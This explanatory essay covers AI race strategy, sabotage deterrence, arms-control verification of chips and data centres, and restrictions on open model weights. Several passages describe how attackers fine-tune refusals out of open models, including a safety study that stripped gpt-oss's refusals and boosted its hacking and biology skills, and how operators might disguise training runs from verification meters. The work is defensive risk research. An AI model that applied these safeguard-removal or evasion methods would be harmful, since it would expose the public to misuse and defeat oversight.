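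Better security would make the problem worse, because the SL5 measures that protect a model's weights from Chinese spies would also stop those spies from seeing how far the project had got or quietly damaging it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like a serious escalation. That advice is hard to reconcile with the security case for a merger, since a merged project would be meant to keep out the same states whose access MAIM depends on.

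### Whether sabotage would be enough

Even successful sabotage might only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers keep earlier copies of a model and can go back to them if someone corrupts a training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's paper, had also taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen sabotage stop either. War games are weak evidence, but there is little other evidence available.

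A delay may not be much of a deterrent when the prize is so large. Suppose a government values global dominance at $50 trillion and its project costs $1 trillion. If sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping the project for good, the government still has a 10% chance of the prize, worth $5 trillion on average. The project would be a bad investment only if the government expected sabotage to work more than 98% of the time. Real leaders may be more cautious, as MIRI acknowledges, because they would dislike a 90% chance of losing $1 trillion. A rival could also threaten a harsher punishment, such as attacks on ordinary industry, but that would bring MAIM much closer to a threat of war.

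Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop, because that country would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and its refusal would show everyone else what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but in making it they concede that sabotage might not reliably stop a rival's project.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. For example, it would be hard to tell who had carried out an attack, and the victim might not be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is a misunderstanding of the plan, which is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because the attack comes before the weapon exists, it can work even if nobody knows who did it.

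The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, however, and Iran does not. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war over a data centre doing apparently harmless work, particularly while many politicians consider superintelligence science fiction. But they don't rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if it believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

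RAND researchers have criticised threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. In a real crisis, each side would probably describe its own actions as self-defence, which is a reason to expect escalation.

Two of those RAND critics, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have also worked on ways to make coming second less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a mix of resilience and mutual restraint. If such defences worked, the $50 trillion prize in the example would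 be smaller, and a modest threat of sabotage might be enough to deter a race.

It also isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) see little sign of it in Chinese leaders' public statements or actions, and note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. A formal American project could persuade Beijing that it had to start racing.

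### The national-project scenario and a possible halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also published by MIRI, compares a US national project with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the national project scenario, the US government takes increasing control of American developers, tries to hold other countries back, and uses AI to speed up its own AI research. It hopes to gain a decisive military advantage and use that advantage to control AI development worldwide.

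They rate the risks of each scenario as follows. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
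| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

These ratings are the judgements of researchers who already believed that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Someone more optimistic about alignment would rate the first column differently. But the comparison between the first two rows doesn't depend on that belief, because both score "high" on loss of control. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to do better than private companies at keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and worse at avoiding war and dictatorship.

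They list seven ways for the project to fail. China could overtake it, terrorists could get hold of its models, or a rival could go to war to stop it. Progress could stall for lack of chips or ideas. The project could build an AI system it couldn't control, or someone could use it to seize power. Even superintelligence might not overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding all seven. The chances aren't independent, since a longer lead would help with several of them, but the project would still have to avoid all seven.

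Barnett and Scher do see one possible advantage. If a single project had absorbed all the American developers, the government might find it easier to slow or stop AI development, because it would have fewer organisations to coordinate. The project could even switch to working on the technology for enforcing a worldwide halt.

The gain from fewer developers may be small. Only a handful of American companies train frontier models, and they do it in huge data centres that are easy to find. A law could require all of them to stop, though a merged project might still react faster in an emergency.

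Neither a merger nor a law would stop China. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if the US paused, it would tell China, share verifiable evidence of the danger, and start negotiating a treaty. China might doubt that a secret military project had stopped, especially one set up to beat it.

A halt would not remove the danger of concentrated power either. Barnett and Scher warn that central control over computing power, which a long halt would require, creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. If a merged project stopped training, its leaders would still have the chips and the finished models, and they could start again before anyone outside knew.

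## Nuclear arms control as a model for AI

A country that paused its AI project would want proof that its rivals had paused too. Governments had the same problem with the atomic bomb. They took more than twenty years to agree on limits on how many countries could have it and how many missiles the superpowers could build.

### What governments tried after 1945

The United States began by publishing part of what it knew. The Smyth Report of August 1945 explained the physics and named the methods that had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, but it left out the bomb's design and much of the engineering. The report gave Americans enough information to debate atomic policy, but it also revealed to every other government which methods worked, which the Manhattan Project had spent heavily to find out.

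In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how countries could control atomic energy together. The committee's consultants, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It concluded that a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to enforce it, "holds no promise" of adequate security. A power reactor also makes plutonium, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. Countries would also keep competing for ore under such a treaty.

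The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, because any government that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules. The plan was conceivable because, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted, rich ores occur in far fewer places than oil. The United States would have to share its knowledge and eventually its plants, but the consultants thought it would lose little in the long run, since "our present monopoly will inevitably disappear."

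Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under his plan, no country could veto punishments, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan in December, and its veto power in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

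Hatz reports two explanations for the failure. The first is that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The second combines this with Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer offer might also have failed, because Stalin's bomb programme was already running at full speed. Sumner Pike of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote that by 1950 the plan had become harder to carry out, because the Soviet Union was making bombs and the United States had large stocks of bomb material. An authority that owns all the material is easiest to set up before anyone has much of it.

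While the UN talks continued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which restricted nearly all information about making bombs and bomb material, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. The Act allowed the death penalty for the worst disclosures. It also cut off Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb, from this information. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

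### Limits that countries could check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) had a more modest aim than the Baruch Plan. Five countries that already had the bomb could keep it, but promised to negotiate about disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power. They also let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure their nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy in a plant's records has to be to matter.

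Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has also had failures. Iraq hid much of its weapons programme from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

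Limits on the superpowers' own missiles depended on what each side could observe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare failed talks in 1964 with the similar SALT I talks, which produced an agreement in 1972. They attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to check fixed missile silos without the other side's help.

Satellites could not keep track of missiles on trucks, so the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors on the ground. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons factories, and the two sides settled on a narrower system. At the one missile factory the Americans could monitor, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The later START I treaty, which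 limited long-range weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

### Chips, data centres and weights

Nuclear arms control agreements relied on a scarce material, facilities that outsiders could see, weapons they could count, and a fear both sides shared. AI chips and data centres meet the first three conditions fairly well, but model weights don't meet any of them.

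| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Chips and data centres | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Uranium ore and the plants to process it | Advanced chips, which very few factories can make | None, because copying a file costs almost nothing |
| Visible facilities | Reactors, enrichment plants, missile silos | Large data centres, but not small ones | None, because the file fits on a few disks |
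| Something to count | Missiles and kilograms of material | Chips with unique identifiers | No reliable way to count copies |
| Shared fear | Nuclear war | Partly present: the US and China have begun talks | The same fear, but nobody can recall a downloaded file |

Governments could track new chips quite easily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

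How easily outsiders can see a data centre depends on its size. The table below uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and gives sizes in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. The last column assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate for 29 days, or 2.5 million seconds.

| Chips | Power | What an outsider could see | Operations in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
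| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal | 10²⁶ |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site might be harder to find if its owner tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

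A hidden site with 10,000 chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the lowest limit in a month, while one with 10,000 would need eight years to break the highest. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it lets more dangerous models through, and this problem grows every year as training methods improve.

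Finished weights are much harder to control. Stored at one byte each, GLM-5.3's 750 billion weights would fit in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and no satellite could find that server. Someone who improved a published model would also be hard to catch. One draft treaty sets a separate post-training limit of 10²³ operations, which the chips in a single container could reach in a month. So a treaty could plausibly control who trains large new models, but it would have little effect on what people do with models that are already public.

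### Whether both sides are afraid enough

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

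10*p* ≥ 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even rather poor verification would be enough.

But the result depends on how leaders value each outcome. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be at least 50% sure that the other would hold back. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes something closer to the second case when he argues for a government project, since he expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage and thinks the winner can probably keep control of the technology. Inspectors can't settle this kind of disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence is.

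In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of what both now call "super intelligence", and to have a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

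None of this limits what either country can build. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The NPT followed in 1968 and SALT I in 1972. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think a similar scare over AI could bring rivals together quickly, but only if they had a way to check on each other (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

### When inspections are dangerous

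Arms control can fail even when both countries would gain from it. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one country might secretly arm and another watches it. A deal works only if the first country expects to lose by cheating. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. *S* is the reward for keeping the deal, *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. The cheating side loses *S* if the other side detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become obvious.

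Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If arming has a 10% chance of success, the watcher must be able to detect it at least 44% of the time. If the chance of success rises to 15%, that minimum rises to 76%. Faster progress in AI would raise the chance of success, because a cheater could finish before anyone noticed.

Closer inspection raises τ, but it can also show the inspecting country where to attack. Past some point, that country would gain more by using what it has learned to attack than by keeping the deal. If that point were at a τ of 60%, the two countries could still agree in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

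Their best evidence comes from the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and checking would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have seen how few weapons it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

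Iraq feared that inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein himself. In the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to search his palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American intelligence officers had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the searches even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

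A large data centre is easy to see, but an inspector who wants to know what it is training may ask for the code, data and weights, which would let a rival copy the model if they leaked. A plan of the building would help a rival sabotage it, which matters if countries are threatening to disable each other's AI projects. Military work makes inspection harder still. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) gives the example of a state that withholds a test result because it would reveal that the state's model can track mobile nuclear launchers.

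*The Manhattan Trap* suggests separating the computers that train frontier models from those the military uses. Inspectors could then visit the training site without learning much about the armed forces. This would help, but a bank and an army may later use the same general model, so its weights would still be a military secret. A secret government project that did everything at one protected site would be especially hard to inspect. Separate companies with ordinary customers would have fewer military secrets to protect in their data centres.

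### Checking a data centre without reading its secrets

Researchers are trying to build an AI equivalent of the missile-factory sensor, which would check one thing and reveal little else. Baker and colleagues describe six partly independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on these fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. Their proposals cover rules for thousands of chips running for months, so they would not catch someone using a few servers.

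Counting chips is one of the easier verification tasks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rate it as highly feasible within a year. They estimate that putting guards and cameras at a data centre's gates, an idea from START, would take less than two years.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a method based on power use. During training, chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. A meter on the building's power supply could detect the pattern without any access to the computers. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate.

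An operator could disguise training by greatly varying the amount of work in each step. This hid the pattern in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, disguised training also needed about two to four times as much compute. These results are promising, but they come from simulated data, and other programs with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Other researchers have tested closer measurements on real chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, but doubt that inspectors would often get such close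 access. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal the data itself. Inspectors would keep the hashes while the operator kept the data. The inspectors could then pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

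Nobody has built this device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not directly stop the work. It would also not help with data centres that inspectors had never found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the main weakness of any treaty as dangerous models come to need less compute.

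In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which draws on past cooperation to examine what the US and Chinese governments could realistically check.

### Whether openness prevents an arms race

Ashutosh Jogalekar, a science writer, and Charles Oppenheimer, Robert Oppenheimer's grandson, argue that secrecy cannot give lasting security in AI, and that openness is therefore the way to avoid an arms race. The physicist Niels Bohr took a similar view in 1944, when he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before distrust took hold. The consultants of 1946 also expected other countries to catch up whatever America did.

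The claim about secrecy is largely right. The Atomic Energy Act did not stop the Soviet Union or Britain from building nuclear weapons, and the best open AI models are only months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Secrecy also makes rivals assume the worst, as Americans did in the late 1950s when they imagined a Soviet lead in missiles. Openness could also make an agreement look fairer. Hatz cites the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject a deal that seems to lock in one country's lead, and a country that shared its technology would be harder to accuse of seeking that.

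The nuclear precedent doesn't show that developers should publish their weights. People who learned from published physics how a bomb worked still had to get the ore and build the factories, whereas anyone who downloads published weights already has the product. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. The consultants of 1946 would share knowledge only under a plan that gave an international authority control of the uranium. No such authority exists for AI, and one that controlled chips would still have trouble stopping small groups from running a published model.

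Jogalekar and Oppenheimer could reply that secret weights will leak too, so keeping them private only buys time. That may be true, but a delay can still be useful. The nuclear treaties also achieved a kind of openness without requiring anyone to reveal a weapon's design. AI developers could likewise declare their large training runs, publish the results of safety tests and admit inspectors while keeping the weights private. If the agreement failed, they could stop sharing information, much as a country can leave the NPT with three months' notice. They could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

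## The security case for restricting weights

Because nobody can take back a downloaded model, some people want developers to keep the most capable weights private. Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI model can help someone cause grave harm, such as a pandemic or an attack on a power grid.
2. Publishing the weights gives attackers something they don't already have.
3. The safeguards in published weights do not last.
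4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. Attackers gain more from the model than defenders do.

If all five premises are true of a model, publishing its weights makes the world more dangerous, and the other benefits of release would have to outweigh that danger. A small model that summarises emails fails the first premise, so nobody needs to restrict it.

### Whether models can help cause grave harm

The evidence on hacking is now strong. Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the model attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to profserious's *The 'Mythos Moment'*. AISI says this model and GPT-5.5 represent some of the largest jumps in hacking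 ability it has seen since it began testing. Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, but several companies' models also broke into real systems that summer.

The evidence on biology is weaker. In 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its products as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but only as a precaution. The same year, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

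AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues instead that governments should need specific evidence of harm before restricting AI, as they do with speech and electricity. It cites an international scientific report that found the real-world effect of AI on cyberattacks and biological weapons unclear. The article came out about seven months before Mythos Preview, so its view of hacking is out of date. Its demand for evidence is still fair in biology, but hard to meet because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

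### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If ten free models already explain how to pick a lock, releasing an eleventh that gives the same explanation adds no marginal risk.

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further. They assumed the attacker had technical experts, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Developers had usually tested how often the released version of a model refused dangerous requests.

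The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model's score on a hard science test held up. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They mainly compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level.

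| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3–5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below human experts |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |
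| Professional-level hacking challenges | Below o3; an estimated 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75% of them |

Someone searching published code for flaws could make 367 tries, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI therefore published the weights.

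The method was a big improvement on counting refusals, but it shows only what one team managed in one attempt. Wallace and colleagues had little training data, used simple tools and did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. When Z.ai later built GLM-5.3, it more than doubled a hacking score through post-training alone, so a state with its own AI laboratory might get far more out of a published model than this study did. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so gpt-oss's lead over those models was probably smaller than it looked.

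Small increases in risk can also add up over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model is three points better than the last at some dangerous task, and each developer calls that negligible. After ten releases, attackers have gained thirty points, although no developer decided to give them that much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the comparison with other models "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable tests.

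Those releases also show that OpenAI would have achieved little by holding gpt-oss back. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applies the same reasoning to the restrictions on Mythos. But the best closed models are still several months ahead of the open ones, so a developer that keeps one private can delay attackers by about that long, which is useful only if defenders use the time.

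### Why safeguards on published weights do not last

The filters, monitoring and account bans that developers use with closed models don't work on a model running on someone else's computer. The model still has the refusals it learned in post-training, but its new owner can train them away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that people can consistently defeat existing methods of making refusals hard to remove within a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, already has thousands of models without their safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while training a model for something harmless.

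Some models rarely refuse harmful requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

A developer who publishes only the finished assistant and withholds the base model, which never learned to refuse, reduces the danger very little, because post-training leaves most of the base model's knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. Someone who removes the refusals gets nearly everything the base model knew, plus the skills that post-training added, such as following instructions and using tools. For most attackers that is better than the base model, which they would have to post-train themselves.

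The base model is still useful to a company that wants to apply its own post-training methods without another developer's post-training getting in the way, and to researchers who study what each stage of training changes. But a developer who thinks a base model is too dangerous to publish should usually think the same of the assistant built on it.

### Models that never learn the dangerous parts

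If refusals don't last, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version sent some of those documents to a small AI model for a second check, which used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

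The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had no list of answers to compare. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on related biology papers. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could.

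That attack is still modest. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and anyone who can do that can easily do more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The biology texts they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and those texts are fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. The difficulty of getting the text would stop many amateurs but not a government.

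The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions if someone gave them a document containing the answer. The model may add little here, since that person could read the document themselves. Another safeguard, which scrambles the way a model processes a dangerous subject, made it harder to get answers this way. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained them and supplied documents.

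OpenAI had also cut some of the biology texts in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without this cut and found that gpt-oss was not clearly weaker in biology. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that a developer has to remove nearly all of the dangerous material for filtering to work.

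Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers, and giving them a model that has it would require another training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to avoid the extra run. The model gets a small block of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text updates the model's general weights as usual. Training on virology always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The developer can later delete the module, which removes much of the virology knowledge.

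The main experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Since each can be present or absent, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering needs a new run for every version, so the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared took five times as much training.

To measure how much knowledge was left, they calculated a ratio:

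compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same score ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at the subject as an ordinary one. In one experiment, only half of the training texts had labels giving their subject, which is closer to real conditions. Filtering left a ratio of 0.85, because the unlabelled texts on sensitive subjects stayed in the training data. Deleting modules left a ratio of 0.60, and the model could still predict text on the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Much of that ability is probably general knowledge of language.

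A developer could publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version to vetted users. Switching the modules off would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could switch them back on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never. The largest test model had 5 billion weights, compared with about 750 billion in GLM-5.3. The simulated attacker had half a million tokens of training text, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Nobody knows yet whether post-training would undo the separation.

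Hacking may be especially hard to separate from ordinary programming, because it uses the same knowledge. The researchers measured how well their models predicted cybersecurity papers, which is quite different from breaking into a computer.

### Waiting when a release is permanent

AISI describes open weights as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts how a Commerce Department order on June 12, 2026 took Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days. No government could have done the same to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published the next day. R Street sees the shutdown as a warning to customers, who lost a service they were paying for. A safety official might see it as proof that a closed model can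 be stopped in an emergency.

A developer who holds a model back can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear. But waiting also has a cost. Suppose six more months of testing would show whether a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *H* the harm it would then do, and *B* the benefit that users lose by waiting. Let *m* be the share of the harm that attackers could not have done with other models anyway. Waiting is worthwhile if

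*p* × *m* × *H* > *B*

If *p* is 5% and nothing else could do the same harm, *m* is 1 and *H* has to be more than 20 times *B*. If other models would allow 90% of the harm anyway, *m* is 0.1 and *H* has to be more than 200 times *B*. So the permanence of release matters a great deal for a model far ahead of the others, and much less for one similar to those people can already download.

How long the danger lasts also matters. A hacking model from 2026 may be nearly useless to criminals in 2030 if software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous biological virus would remain a threat for much longer.

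### Claude Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders "a head start", in the words of its *Claude Project Glasswing*. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access at first and used the model to look for flaws in their own software. Some of the flaws it found in widely used programs were decades old. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A few months could make a large difference because, after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it.

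In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort questioned whether this work needed a restricted model. He works for AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws. He gave eight cheap models, most of them open, the piece of the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos had found its best-known flaw. All eight detected the flaw, including a small version of gpt-oss that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results were mixed on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. The larger gpt-oss identified the whole problem, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

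*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort had already picked out the right piece of code for the cheaper models and explained what it was for, whereas Mythos had to find it in a whole operating system. When Fort's team later showed six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone. Mythos had also built a working attack, which Fort did not ask the cheaper models to do. Fort answered that these were small experiments, and that AISLE's full system matches or beats Mythos at finding new flaws in heavily tested software. AISLE has a long record of finding flaws that outsiders have confirmed, but Fort made the comparison himself and his company benefits from it.

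R Street cites AISLE's results, similar work by the security firm Vidoc, and a claim by the Japanese company Sakana AI that its system matched Mythos. It concludes that Anthropic had controlled access to one model while the capability spread anyway. Fort's experiments support a narrower conclusion, that cheap models can do much of the analysis once they are told where to look.

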